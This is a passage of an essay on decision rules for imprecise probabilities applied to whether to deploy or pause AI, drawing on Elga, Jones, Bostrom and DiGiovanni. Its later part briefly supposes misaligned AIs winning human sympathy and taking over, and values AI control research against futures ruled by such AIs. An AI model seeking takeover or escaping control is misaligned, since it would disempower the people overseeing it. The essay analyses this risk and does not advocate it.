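Maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two options, such as releasing a model or waiting. If a company can also choose a short delay as a compromise, E-admissibility might exclude the delay because it isn't the best option under any probability in the range, while maximality permits it because neither releasing nor waiting is better under every probability in the range.

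Unanimous dominance permits the one-in-four chance of $120 because no other ticket can pay that much. A wide background can rule it out. Compared with that ticket, the sure $45 has an expected gain of 0.75 × 45 = $33.75 and an expected loss of 0.25 × 75 = $18.75, a ratio of 1.8. If the background's density varies by less than a factor of 1.8 over every $120 range, the sure $45 dominates, and unanimous dominance permits the same three tickets as maximality. In general, the wider the background, the closer unanimous dominance comes to maximality with value itself as the utility function.

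The three remaining tickets are unranked rather than equally good. Even if the prize on red rises to $101, red doesn't dominate black, because black is still the better bet if only 30 balls are red.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, consider who should settle a choice that a range of probabilities leaves open. Their forecaster reports a range, such as a 50% to 70% chance of rain, to a decision-maker who acts on it. Both people rank actions by expected utility under every probability in the range, which can leave them undecided. The forecaster can't resolve the indecision without pretending to know more than he does, so the decision-maker has to supply a rule for combining the probabilities, such as averaging them or using the worst case.

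But a forecaster who knows the decision rule in advance can distort his report to suit it. Singh and colleagues therefore have the decision-maker tell him only how likely she is to use each rule, and they prove that a suitably randomised scoring system then rewards him for reporting his range honestly. A similar division of labour would make sense for AI. Safety evaluators could report the range of risk, and whoever is accountable for the release would have to state how to act on it.

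### Values that are only partly comparable

Unanimous dominance uses only the order of the payoffs, while maximality needs a complete utility function. Jansen and colleagues develop a method that needs more information than the first but less than the second. A person ranks the outcomes as far as she can, and also ranks some of the improvements from one outcome to another by size. One option is then better than another if it has the higher expected utility for every probability distribution in the credal set and every utility function that fits those rankings.

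One of their examples has four outcomes, which we can call best, good, poor and worst, and two states of the world. The person knows only that the first state is no more likely than the second.

| | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| Bold option | Worst | Best |
| Cautious option | Good | Poor |

The bold option has the only chance of the best outcome and the only chance of the worst, so neither option unanimously dominates. Now suppose she judges that going from poor to best is a bigger improvement than going from worst to good. The bold option's advantage in expected utility is

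Pr(second) × [u(best) − u(poor)] − Pr(first) × [u(good) − u(worst)].

The first product has the larger improvement and a probability at least as high, so the advantage is positive. She should choose the bold option, even though she hasn't assigned a numerical value to any outcome or an exact probability to either state.

This could help people who find it absurd to put a number on how bad human extinction would be. They may still be sure that it would be a greater loss than a year's delay in curing diseases. If waiting would prevent extinction, that judgement is enough to favour waiting when extinction is otherwise at least as likely as not. For smaller risks, they would also have to say roughly how many times greater the loss is.

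In a longer example, a woman has three job offers whose salaries and benefits depend on the economy. She can rank four economic scenarios by probability, but she can't give the probabilities, and she can't compare benefits such as child care and flexible hours. The first offer is better than both of the others in each of the three most likely scenarios. In the least likely one, it leaves her with the lowest salary and no benefits.

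The unanimous comparison ranks none of the three offers. If all four scenarios are equally likely, a utility function concerned almost entirely with avoiding that bad result favours another job. Jansen and colleagues still recommend the first offer, partly because it is the only one that some utility function makes best under every probability distribution in the credal set. This is reasonable for choosing a job, but it sets aside the most cautious utility functions. People disagree about those functions in decisions about AI, where the unlikely scenario might be extinction.

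### The case for precise credences

Dominance rules for ranges of probabilities would be unnecessary if rational people always had precise credences. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people do, because no acceptable rule connects a range of credences to action. He applies this argument even to cases where a range seems more natural than an exact credence. In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and your credence that the next object will be toothpaste might range from, say, 10% to 80%.

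His argument uses two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow.

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Someone offers you Bet A and then immediately offers you Bet B. You know this in advance, you care only about money, and you learn nothing about the weather between the two offers. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so rejecting both would be irrational. Someone who maximises expected value with a precise credence would never reject both, because Bet A is favourable at any credence below 60% and Bet B at any credence above 40%.

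As the probability rises from 10% to 80% across its range, the expected value of Bet A falls from $12.50 to −$5, and that of Bet B rises from −$7.50 to $10. Maximality and E-admissibility allow you to accept or reject each bet when it is considered alone, so you may reject both and give up the certain $5 you would gain by taking both.

A stricter rule, such as betting according to the midpoint of your range, 45%, could prevent this. But then a ticket that pays $100 if it rains is worth exactly $45 to you. Elga thinks that if the evidence is too vague to support an exact credence, it is also too vague to support an exact price.

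Rejecting a bet gives you no new evidence about the weather, so it shouldn't make you more confident that it will rain, any more than putting on a rain poncho should. This is a problem for another idea, that rejecting Bet A narrows your range to between 60% and 80% and so commits you to Bet B.

You could also plan to take Bet B if you reject Bet A, or judge the two choices as a sequence. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. Whether she has just rejected Bet A or never heard of it, Bet B offers her the same payoffs and she has the same beliefs about rain. He concludes that rationality can't require her to take Bet B in one situation and leave it optional in the other.

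### Replies to Elga

Isaac Levi, one of the philosophers whom Elga criticises, accepts that a rational person may reject both bets. He does not think a person must use the same probability in two separate decisions. Chandler responds in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that at least one model of imprecise credences satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle.

If you choose a complete plan at the start, unanimous dominance forbids rejecting both bets, since taking both pays $5 more whatever the weather. The difficulty is sticking to the plan. Defenders of resolute choice, such as David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, hold that a rational person sometimes follows a plan even when breaking it would serve her desires equally well at the time, because people who keep their plans do better overall. Elga finds a rule against breaking plans no more plausible than a rule against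 breaking mirrors. His argument therefore depends on his claim that Sally's earlier choices can't matter.

Someone who follows only stochastic dominance can face the same problem even with precise credences. Suppose her credence in rain is exactly 50%. Each bet then gives her an even chance of winning $15 or losing $10, and neither bet dominates refusing it. She may reject both, just like the person with a range. With a wide background, each bet would dominate refusing it, because its possible gain is 1.5 times its possible loss. The bets still wouldn't dominate for the person with the range, since each has a negative expected value under part of her credal set.

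Elga's conclusion would also do little to settle the dispute about AI, because he says the same evidence may permit more than one precise credence. The company that releases at 1% and the company that waits at 3% could therefore both be perfectly rational.

The main objection to precise credences is that they add detail the evidence doesn't support. Levi calls a definite number in such cases "unwarranted and arbitrary", and James Joyce regards imprecise credences as the proper response to unspecific evidence. The objection is strong when a decision depends on whether a best guess is above or below 1.8%, as in the first invented example of releasing or waiting.

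The ends of a range can be arbitrary too. If a company can't defend a best guess of 2%, it may not be able to defend a range of 1% to 3% over one of 0.8% to 3.5%. Scott Sturgeon has suggested that the range itself should have vague boundaries. The exact endpoints don't matter if one option dominates throughout the range and well beyond it. But if the ranking changes close to one end, the company has to defend that endpoint as precisely as it would a best guess.

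## A deploy-or-pause choice worked through

Suppose a company must either deploy a system or pause permanently. Let pausing be worth 0. Deploying gains 1 if it goes well and loses 10 if it ends in disaster, which has probability *q*. These payoffs are illustrative, not estimates.

Deploying has an expected value of (1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 1 − 11*q*, which is positive when *q* is below 1/11, or about 9.1%. Without a background, neither option dominates at any *q* between 0 and 1, because deploying can gain 1 or lose 10 and pausing can do neither.

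### One threshold from each tail

Now let the company care about the total value of the world, and let its uncertainty about everything else, Z, follow a Laplace distribution with scale *b*. As with the Basic Gamble, deploying has the better chance of reaching any level *x* if success is likelier to lift the total to *x* than disaster is to pull it below:

(1 − *q*) × Pr(*x* − 1 ≤ Z < *x*) > *q* × Pr(*x* ≤ Z < *x* + 10).

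Well below the centre, the density at *z* is proportional to e^(*z*/*b*). The probability of the one-unit stretch is then proportional to 1 − e^(−1/*b*), and that of the ten-unit stretch to e^(10/*b*) − 1. The level *x* cancels, so a single condition covers the whole lower tail. Deploying is ahead there if

*q* < (1 − e^(−1/*b*)) ÷ [(1 − e^(−1/*b*)) + (e^(10/*b*) − 1)].

Above the centre, the density falls instead of rising, and the two probabilities are proportional to e^(1/*b*) − 1 and 1 − e^(−10/*b*). Pausing is ahead throughout the upper tail if

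*q* > (e^(1/*b*) − 1) ÷ [(e^(1/*b*) − 1) + (1 − e^(−10/*b*))].

The levels in between need no separate check. As *x* rises, the one-unit stretch never becomes less likely relative to the ten-unit stretch, so deploying compares least favorably with pausing in the lower tail and most favorably in the upper tail. An option that is better even in the tail where it compares least favorably is better at every level, so deploying dominates below the first threshold and pausing above the second.

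| Scale of the background, *b* | Deploying dominates if *q* is below | Pausing dominates if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
| No background | Never | Never |
| 1 | 0.003% | 63.2% |
| 10 | 5.2% | 14.3% |
| 100 | 8.6% | 9.6% |
| 1,000 | 9.05% | 9.14% |

If the risk is 10%, slightly above break-even, and *b* is 10, deploying raises the chance of falling short of any very low total by 8.6%, but it also raises the chance of reaching any high total by 3.1%. A cautious person will therefore pause, and a bold one may deploy. If *b* is 100 and the risk is the same, deploying still raises the chance of falling short of a low total, by about 0.16%, but it now lowers the chance of reaching a high one, by about 0.05%. These differences are tiny, but they all favour pausing, so the bold person no longer has a reason to deploy.

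The thresholds also show how much disagreement a background leaves. A cautious person with the utility function −e^(−*x*/*b*) who ignores the background would deploy exactly when *q* is below the first threshold, which is 5.2% for *b* = 10. A gambler with the utility function e^(*x*/*b*) who also ignores it would pause exactly when *q* is above the second, which is 14.3%. Among people with utility functions of this kind, a background of scale *b* leaves disagreement only between those who are less cautious than the first person and less risk-seeking than the second.

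### When the risk is a range

If the company can't defend a single value of *q*, it can ask whether one option dominates throughout its range.

| Range for *q* | Expected value of deploying | Result when *b* = 10 | Result when *b* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 0.89 to 0.45 | Deploying dominates | Deploying dominates |
| 5% to 20% | 0.45 to −1.2 | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| 10% to 30% | −0.1 to −2.3 | Unsettled | Pausing dominates |

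For the range from 10% to 30%, the result depends on the width of the background. Pausing dominates throughout the range once *b* exceeds about 51. If the loss of 10 stands for the 8 billion people now alive, the middle half of the background must then be more than about 57 billion lives wide. This raises the problem discussed earlier of whether anyone's uncertainty is that wide and independent of the choice.

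A company that is also unsure of *b* needs to check only the narrowest Laplace background it considers possible, because a wider one is equivalent to the narrowest plus independent noise. A normal background in its credal set would still prevent unanimous dominance.

No background can settle the choice for a range of 5% to 20%, because break-even, at 9.1%, lies inside it. Ranges that end just short of break-even are also hard to settle, because when *b* is large the undecided band extends about 45/*b* percentage points to either side of break-even. A company whose range runs from 5% to 9% therefore needs a scale *b* of roughly 500 before deploying dominates.

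A wide background can therefore settle how cautious to be, leaving only the question of whether the whole range for *q* lies on one side of 9.1%. But that break-even figure depends on the payoffs. If the loss could be anything from 5 to 50 times the gain, break-even could be anywhere from 16.7% down to 2.0%, and a company that was certain *q* was exactly 8% would still not know whether to deploy or pause. Disagreement about how good success would be can therefore prevent a dominance verdict just as disagreement about the risk can.

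### Growth against extinction

Economic models can derive the payoffs from assumptions about income and health. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a planner who decides how many years to run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a constant annual risk of killing everyone. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption per person.

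Running the AI for another year brings growth of *g* and an expected loss equal to the annual risk, δ, times the value of a year of life. That value rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose. The planner should run the AI until a year of life is worth *g* ÷ δ years of consumption, and should never start if a year of life is already worth more than that.

With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, the planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How long it takes to reach that point depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, however much consumption grows.

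| γ | Best running time | Consumption afterwards, if humanity survives | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2%, the planner should never switch the AI on, whichever of the three values γ takes, because *g* ÷ δ is then 5 and a year of life is already worth more than that, at 6. The planner should switch it on only if the annual risk is below about 1.7%. Jones admits that both risk figures are completely made up.

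His second model needs no annual figure because it calculates how large a one-time risk the planner should accept. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, growth either rises to 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite (a "singularity"), and mortality either stays the same or halves. The planner discounts the future by 1% a year, after allowing for births. The table gives the highest risk at which adopting AI still raises expected welfare.

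| γ | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity, same mortality | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

We can restate each cutoff as a ratio like the one in the worked case. A cutoff of 1.9% means extinction is about 52 times as bad as success is good, and a cutoff of 95.1% means success is about 19 times as good as extinction is bad. The invented ratio of 10 to 1 is well inside this range, but so is almost any other ratio someone might propose.

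I don't think dominance removes disagreement about γ, even though economists call γ a coefficient of risk aversion. In this model γ also determines how much better off people are when they become richer, and therefore how large the gain is. The planner already maximises expected total welfare, which is what a wide background would push people towards. Two people who disagree about γ would therefore still disagree however wide the background was.

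Longer lives change the result so much because, as Jones puts it, they are "in the same units" as existential risk. The ceiling on utility limits the gain from extra consumption but not from extra years of life. At γ = 2 with 10% growth, halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%. A planner should therefore refuse a 10% risk if they expect only higher incomes, but accept it if they also expect people to live to 200.

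Lowering the discount rate can raise or lower the cutoff. In the singularity case with γ = 2, a planner who lowers the rate from 1% to −0.45% gives the future much more weight. If mortality stays the same, the cutoff then falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the future at risk counts for more. If mortality halves, the cutoff rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because future people would live longer too. Part of that rise comes from assuming a constant birth rate, which means that lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. Jones checks the logic in a simpler world with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting. Doubling everyone's lifespan there doubles the population, and a utilitarian would accept an extinction risk of up to 50% to achieve it.

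In the model, the certain death of a tenth of the population counts as no worse than a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies. Jones notes that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the cutoffs. Stochastic dominance can't decide whether extinction is worse. If only the number of deaths matters, the two prospects have equal expected values, and no background makes either dominate the other. If the end of humanity is an additional loss, that loss belongs in the payoffs.

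Neither model lets the planner make AI safer. Jones says that delay may be best until further work can no longer reduce the risk, and that calculations like his apply after that. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) lists a later paper on how much to spend on reducing the risk.

### Adding a pause to Jones's model

Tom Houlden's forum post *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) adds the option to pause. It first corrects the comparison with a world without AI. In Jones's first model, the economy stops growing when the AI is off. If the economy instead grows at an ordinary 2% a year without AI, and risk builds up over time, the planner has less to gain from AI. For γ = 1.01, 10% growth with AI and a 1% annual risk, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15.

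Houlden then considers a six-month pause, after which AI produces growth of 30% a year. Running the AI carries a 1% annual risk without the pause, and either 0.95% or 0.9% with it. The pause also postpones the growth, which matters to anyone who discounts the future. In the cases Houlden tries, the pause raises welfare only if extra consumption keeps much of its value (a low γ) and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger risk reduction. The largest gain in the discounted value of the future is 3.27%, and the losses are around 0.4%.

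When the planner can choose the length of the pause, Houlden assumes that the annual risk shrinks by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In the original results, the calculated best pauses included ones of 5 and 13 years, the longer of which cut the annual risk from 1% to 0.27%. In many other cases, the calculated best choice was not to pause. Houlden added a correction in August 2025 because the code had stopped at local optima, which are pause lengths that beat only nearby alternatives. A new version of the code finds worthwhile pauses that the original missed. The first results were therefore too pessimistic about pausing, and the calculations no longer support the original statement that only fast safety progress could justify a pause.

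The post's model also leaves out two things that matter to a real company. Houlden points out that a pause can reveal whether the AI is dangerous at all, and that waiting makes AI safer only if somebody does the safety work.

### Counting the years of people now alive

Bostrom asks which launch date would give people now alive the most years of life. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. After a successful launch, everyone faces the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone at once. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching gives more expected years as long as the risk of failure is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. If success would add only 20 years, the cutoff drops to 33.3%.

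When waiting makes the launch safer, the best policy is to stop waiting once the remaining risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*).

Here *m*₀ is today's annual death rate of 1/40, *m*₁ is the later rate of 1/1,400, and *r* is the continuous rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. The numerator is the extra mortality people face while they wait. A higher starting risk makes the wait longer but doesn't change how much risk remains at launch.

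| Share of the risk that safety work removes each year | Best wait from a 5% risk | Best wait from a 20% risk | Best wait from a 50% risk | Stop waiting when the risk reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

If safety work removes only a tenth of the risk each year, the best choice in the model is to launch when the chance that everyone dies is almost one in five. Several assumptions can reverse such a result. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching drops from 97.1% to about 44%. If the risk is 50% and safety work can't reduce it, the best choice therefore changes from launching at once to never launching. If life after a launch would also be twice as good, launching at once becomes the best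 choice again.

Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest just after a capable system exists, because researchers can then study the real thing. In one scenario, a system is ready now and safety work reduces the risk at 70% a year for about four months, at 25% a year for the next year, and at 5% a year after that. It is best to launch immediately if the starting risk is 1%, to pause for under four months if it is 5%, and to pause for about 16 months if it is 20%. In all eight of his scenarios, periodic safety tests raise expected utility compared with a fixed launch date, by between 0.06% and 3.6%, because the decision-maker can launch early after good results and wait after bad ones.

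This analysis leaves out future generations. Bostrom cites his 2003 work as showing that very long delays can be best for someone who counts future generations. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom reads the 2026 paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom replied to similar criticism that he would not endorse the narrow view as correct all things considered, but that it may be one component of a better view.

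In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) uses a simpler timing model, with humanity's survival as the measure instead. He compares the danger of launching with the danger that something else destroys civilisation during the wait, and was surprised by how easily launching at a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble.

### Where waiting dominates without a background

Bostrom compares average lifespans, but his assumptions also determine a person's chance of living to any given date. Suppose the risk is 10% today and a year of safety work would halve it.

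| Chance that an average person lives at least | Launching now | Waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 more year | 89.9% | 97.5% |
| 10 more years | 89.4% | 92.1% |
| 100 more years | 83.8% | 86.3% |
| 1,000 more years | 44.1% | 45.4% |
| 5,000 more years | 2.5% | 2.6% |

Waiting gives a better chance of living to any given age, so it stochastically dominates launching now, even without background uncertainty. If the year of waiting halves the risk, waiting dominates whenever the starting risk is above about 4.7%, which is almost exactly the level above which it also gives more expected years of life. If the year removes only a tenth of the risk, the starting risk must be above about 20%. In both cases, the year must cut the risk by roughly two percentage points to make up for the people who die while waiting.

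Dominance is possible here because the harm from waiting and the harm from a failed launch are both early deaths, and a successful launch offers the same long life whenever it comes. A person with these probabilities doesn't have to weigh money against survival, and she should wait however cautious or reckless she is about her lifespan.

The probabilities don't have to be exact, either. If she is sure that a year of work would at least halve the risk, waiting dominates across the whole range from 5% to 20%. No background could settle the choice for that range when the alternative was to pause for good.

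In this model, launching now can never dominate waiting, however small the risk. A launch might kill a person today, so waiting always gives them a better chance of surviving the next few days. At a risk of 1%, launching can give a longer expected lifespan, but someone who cares only about living through next week should still wait.

Waiting no longer dominates if life after a launch is better as well as longer and she also discounts the future. Only launching now can then reach the very highest totals, because the better years begin sooner. Either assumption alone has little effect on the result.

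People of different ages would also disagree, even if they shared the same attitude to risk. Someone with five years left to live should wait for the risk to halve only if it starts above about 31%. Bostrom, comparing averages, also finds that people who are old or ill should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and healthy.

The result also doesn't carry over to someone who adds up the years of everyone alive. Waiting a year would almost certainly reduce the total years from a successful launch by about 2.4%, since roughly that share of people would die before the launch could save them. Only launching now can reach the highest total, so she again needs background uncertainty for waiting to stochastically dominate.

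She may not need a very wide background, though, if delaying gives up little of the gain. If the payoffs are again 1 and −10, and a delay lowers the gain from 1 to 0.99 and halves the risk, waiting has a higher expected value than deploying now when *q* is above 0.18%. With a background of scale 10, waiting dominates at every *q* above 0.30%. Even if the delay removes only a tenth of the risk, waiting dominates when *q* is above 1.5%. When the choice was between deploying and pausing for good, the same background left it undecided for *q* from 5.2% to 14.3%.

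If the delay had no downside, the company would only need to know that delaying lowers the risk, not how large the risk is or how bad the disaster would be.

Short delays come close to this. Anthropic adopted a 14-day delay before using new frontier models in its own research. On Bostrom's mortality figures, a delay of that length would have to reduce the risk of a superintelligence launch by only about 0.09 percentage points to dominate for an average person. This estimate excludes any danger from a rival who uses the two weeks to catch up.

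But all these results assume that waiting lowers the risk. If delay sacrifices benefits without lowering the risk under even one member of the credal set, waiting can't dominate under every member. Bostrom thinks some pauses are less likely to backfire than others. A leading company could use part of its lead to take extra precautions, and its pause would end when a competitor caught up. He considers this relatively attractive, although he puts current leads at only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but it could backfire in more ways, so cases in which it raises the risk are harder to rule out.

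## Outcomes that nobody has thought of

A company can guard against a backfiring pause only if it has thought of how the pause might backfire. Even a list as long as Bostrom's is unlikely to be complete, and no list of what a released system might do will be complete either.

Philosophers call this problem unawareness. Some consequences are missing from the list of possible outcomes, and others are described so broadly that nobody can say how good or bad they would be. For example, "a misaligned superintelligence takes over" covers both a future in which it turns everything within reach into paperclips and one in which it leaves humanity 1% of the territory.

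Ranges of probability don't solve this problem. The credal sets in the earlier examples allow a range of probabilities for each outcome, but someone must still list the outcomes and value each one first.

### From unknown odds to unknown outcomes

Mogensen's earlier argument starts from imprecise credences. The indirect effects of a donation on the distant future are probably much larger than its direct effects, and the evidence about them is compatible with a wide range of probabilities. Maximality rules out an option only if some alternative is better under every probability function in the credal set, so it rules out almost nothing here. Mogensen concludes that an impartial donor may not even be required to prefer a charity that prevents malaria to one that grants wishes to sick children.

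Mogensen's donor doesn't know how likely the distant effects are. Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that she also can't describe them well enough to value them. *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni's restatement from June 2026, sets out three premises about someone who values everyone's welfare equally, wherever and whenever they live.

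1. To justify preferring option A to option B on impartial grounds, she must expect that an idealised version of herself, who could add up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value. A rule of thumb that favours A is not enough, unless she has reason to think it tracks those consequences.
2. If her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no grounds to expect A's value to be higher than B's, lower or equal. An exact estimate would be arbitrary, and so would a best guess about which option is better.
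3. For any two options, our understanding is in fact that coarse.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any option to any other on impartial grounds. People would still have other reasons to act, such as the honesty and compassion that DiGiovanni mentions.

The first premise is less demanding than it sounds. Someone who knew the exact physics of a coin toss could predict how the coin would land. We don't know the exact physics, but heads and tails look equally plausible to us, so we can still expect even odds.

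The premise might seem to conflict with stochastic dominance, because deferring to your better-informed self seems to permit you to turn down the extra $20 in Hare's puzzle of the two boxes. DiGiovanni tentatively replies that the two kinds of deference differ. The self who has looked inside the boxes has more evidence than you and so faces a different decision, whereas DiGiovanni's idealised self has only your evidence but can think it through without your limits. He adds that the argument doesn't need an idealised self, only the claim that an impartial person's values concern fully detailed futures, while she can picture only rough versions of them.

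The case for the third premise starts from everyday life, where we either understand how our actions work or have a record of success in similar cases. DiGiovanni thinks we have neither when we try to influence the far future, where people have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their conclusions. Suppose you want to campaign for the welfare of digital minds, and then learn that the campaign might help misaligned AIs win human sympathy and take over. You might reasonably become more pessimistic about the consequences you still haven't thought of, but nobody can say by how much. The considerations that occur to us also depend on our interests and on who we talk to, so they may not be a fair sample.

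DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume the unknown effects cancel out, because not knowing which way they point is no evidence that they balance exactly. Sempere instead appeals to a rule of probability. If you expect future discoveries to raise your estimate on average, you should raise it now, so your current estimate should already allow for what you have yet to discover. The rule is correct for a single probability distribution, but it gives no reason to narrow a credal set, because every member of the set can obey it while the members disagree about how to respond to a discovery.

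It is also unclear how coarse is too coarse. Jim Buhler's *The Train to Arbitraryland* makes this objection and argues that an impartial person can justify a choice in at least some contrived situations. DiGiovanni's test is whether a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. The test is sensible, but two people can apply it to the same AI policy and disagree about which choices are arbitrary.

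### A range of values for every outcome

DiGiovanni's substitute for expected value has four steps.

1. List the outcomes you can think of, and add a catch-all for everything else.
2. Divide each one into more specific versions.
3. Give each version an exact value, but allow several probability distributions over the versions.
4. Calculate the option's expected value under every distribution.

In the takeover example, one distribution might put 80% on the paperclips and 20% on the future where humans keep a share, while another might do the reverse. If the paperclips are worth 0 and the shared future is worth 100, a takeover is worth 20 under the first distribution and 80 under the second. DiGiovanni then compares options by maximality, allowing the values of outcomes to be imprecise as well as their probabilities.

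He applies the method to AI control research, which looks for ways to stop untrustworthy AI systems from doing damage. The research changes the chances of four long-run futures.

| Who settles space and fixes its values | Change in probability, in percentage points | Value of that future |
|---|---|---|
| AIs that have disempowered humanity | −2 to +1 | 0 to 1 |
| Relatively benevolent humans | −0.5 to +1 | 0.2 to 2 |
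| Relatively malevolent humans | Whatever balances the other three | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Anything else | −2.1 to +2.6 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

The research is worth the sum of each change multiplied by the value of that future. In one combination, it makes rule by AIs 2 points less likely, rule by benevolent humans 1 point more likely, rule by malevolent humans 0.1 points more likely, and anything else 0.9 points more likely. If those futures are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0, the total is

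−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058.

If the benevolent future is worth 0.2 instead, the total is −0.0122. DiGiovanni gives three such pairs, each of which starts from different figures.

| What changes | Net value before | Net value after |
|---|---|---|
| The benevolent future is worth a tenth as much | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| The research makes rule by AIs more likely instead of less | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
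| Most of the probability taken from rule by AIs goes to "anything else" | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

In the second pair, rule by AIs is worth 0, so making it more likely does harm only by displacing other futures, which are worth 0.5 on average.

DiGiovanni says he pulled these numbers "out of thin air" to make the point that nobody has better ones. But ranges this wide make the result almost inevitable. The example shows what follows if the evidence allows such wide ranges, and someone who rejects the third premise will deny that it does. Greaves and William MacAskill, for instance, think no reasonable credal set contains a probability assignment implying that work to reduce AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how often such work could backfire.

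The argument doesn't support pausing either. If a release would do enough good under even one member of the credal set, a pause that prevents it can't be better under every member.

### Whether dominance avoids the problem

In 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can, held a competition for critiques of the argument. In one entry in *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), Sempere says he thinks DiGiovanni asks for too much. He holds that we can be confident one option stochastically dominates another even when we are extremely unsure of both expected values. He would put the risk of an existential catastrophe somewhere between 0.2% and 10% whether or not he works to prevent it, but he thinks he could still be confident that working to prevent it dominates not doing so.

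A commenter defending the argument replied that, under severe imprecision, dominance is at least as hard to establish as a difference in expected value. DiGiovanni himself replied that he had never denied that people can compare imprecise quantities. You can know that a bodybuilder lifts more than you without knowing how much either of you can lift. He denies only that we understand the total effects of our actions well enough to compare them that way.

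The commenter's logic is right. If one option unanimously dominates another, it also has the higher expected value under every probability distribution in the credal set, as long as those values are finite, so DiGiovanni's rule already ranks them the same way. Dominance can rank additional pairs of options only where expected values can't, as with Sempere's gambles that have infinite expected values.

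Another of Sempere's examples favours expected value. An action has a probability *p* of making things better by an amount *P*, and a probability *q* of making them worse by *Q*. He knows only that *p* is greater than *q* and *P* is greater than *Q*. The expected value of acting, *pP* − *qQ*, is then positive whatever the numbers are. But acting doesn't dominate, because only acting can make things worse. If he also knows that the improvement is at least twice as likely as the harm and at least twice as large, background uncertainty can make acting dominant. Any Laplace background with a scale of at least *Q* is enough.

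Sempere is right, though, that one can sometimes establish dominance without any numbers. Suppose a stranger offers you either a sealed envelope or the same envelope with $20 clipped to it. You can't list everything that might be inside, but the envelope with the $20 dominates because both offers include the same contents, even if they are something you haven't thought of. *How to Make an Action Better* (2024) studies a related question in economics, namely when changing an action makes it more attractive than a rival, whatever the agent believes. If we don't know her beliefs, we can't work out the lotteries that stochastic dominance compares, so the answer has to come from the payoffs in each state.

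An AI company might look for something like the $20, such as an emergency shutdown system. Releasing a model with the system would dominate releasing it without one if the system cost nothing and changed nothing else. But staff who trust the system might test the model less carefully, and DiGiovanni also raises the worry that control measures could make people complacent. The two releases would then have different unlisted consequences. The unlisted consequences of deploying and pausing differ far more, since those choices lead to different worlds.

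An unlisted outcome can destroy dominance even if it is unlikely. Suppose option A is better than option B by 1 in every listed outcome, but also carries a small chance of a disaster that nobody has listed. The background is a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10.

| Size of the unlisted loss | A has the higher expected value if its chance is below | A dominates if its chance is below |
|---|---|---|
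| 10 | 9.1% | 5.2% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.0004% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | One in 10^44 |

A background with heavier tails would allow larger chances than these, but the largest allowable chance would still fall towards zero as the loss grew. To claim dominance here, a company would have to limit both how likely and how bad the outcomes it hasn't thought of could be.

Some dominance verdicts can hold even if there are outcomes nobody has thought of. Judged by how long an average person would live, waiting a year dominated launching now if the wait cut the risk of a failed launch from 10% to 5%. Waiting would still dominate if unlisted dangers added as much as about 2.8 percentage points to the risk after the wait. The verdict holds because a lifespan can't fall below zero, so by this measure no unforeseen outcome can be worse than death. The total value of the future has no lower limit, so this reasoning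 doesn't apply to it.

### Practical grounds for acting anyway

The competition drew 76 essays. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) lists Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton as the judges and reports that the winning essays did not significantly change their minds. Two of the three had published versions of the argument being challenged, so the reasons they gave matter more than whether they were persuaded.

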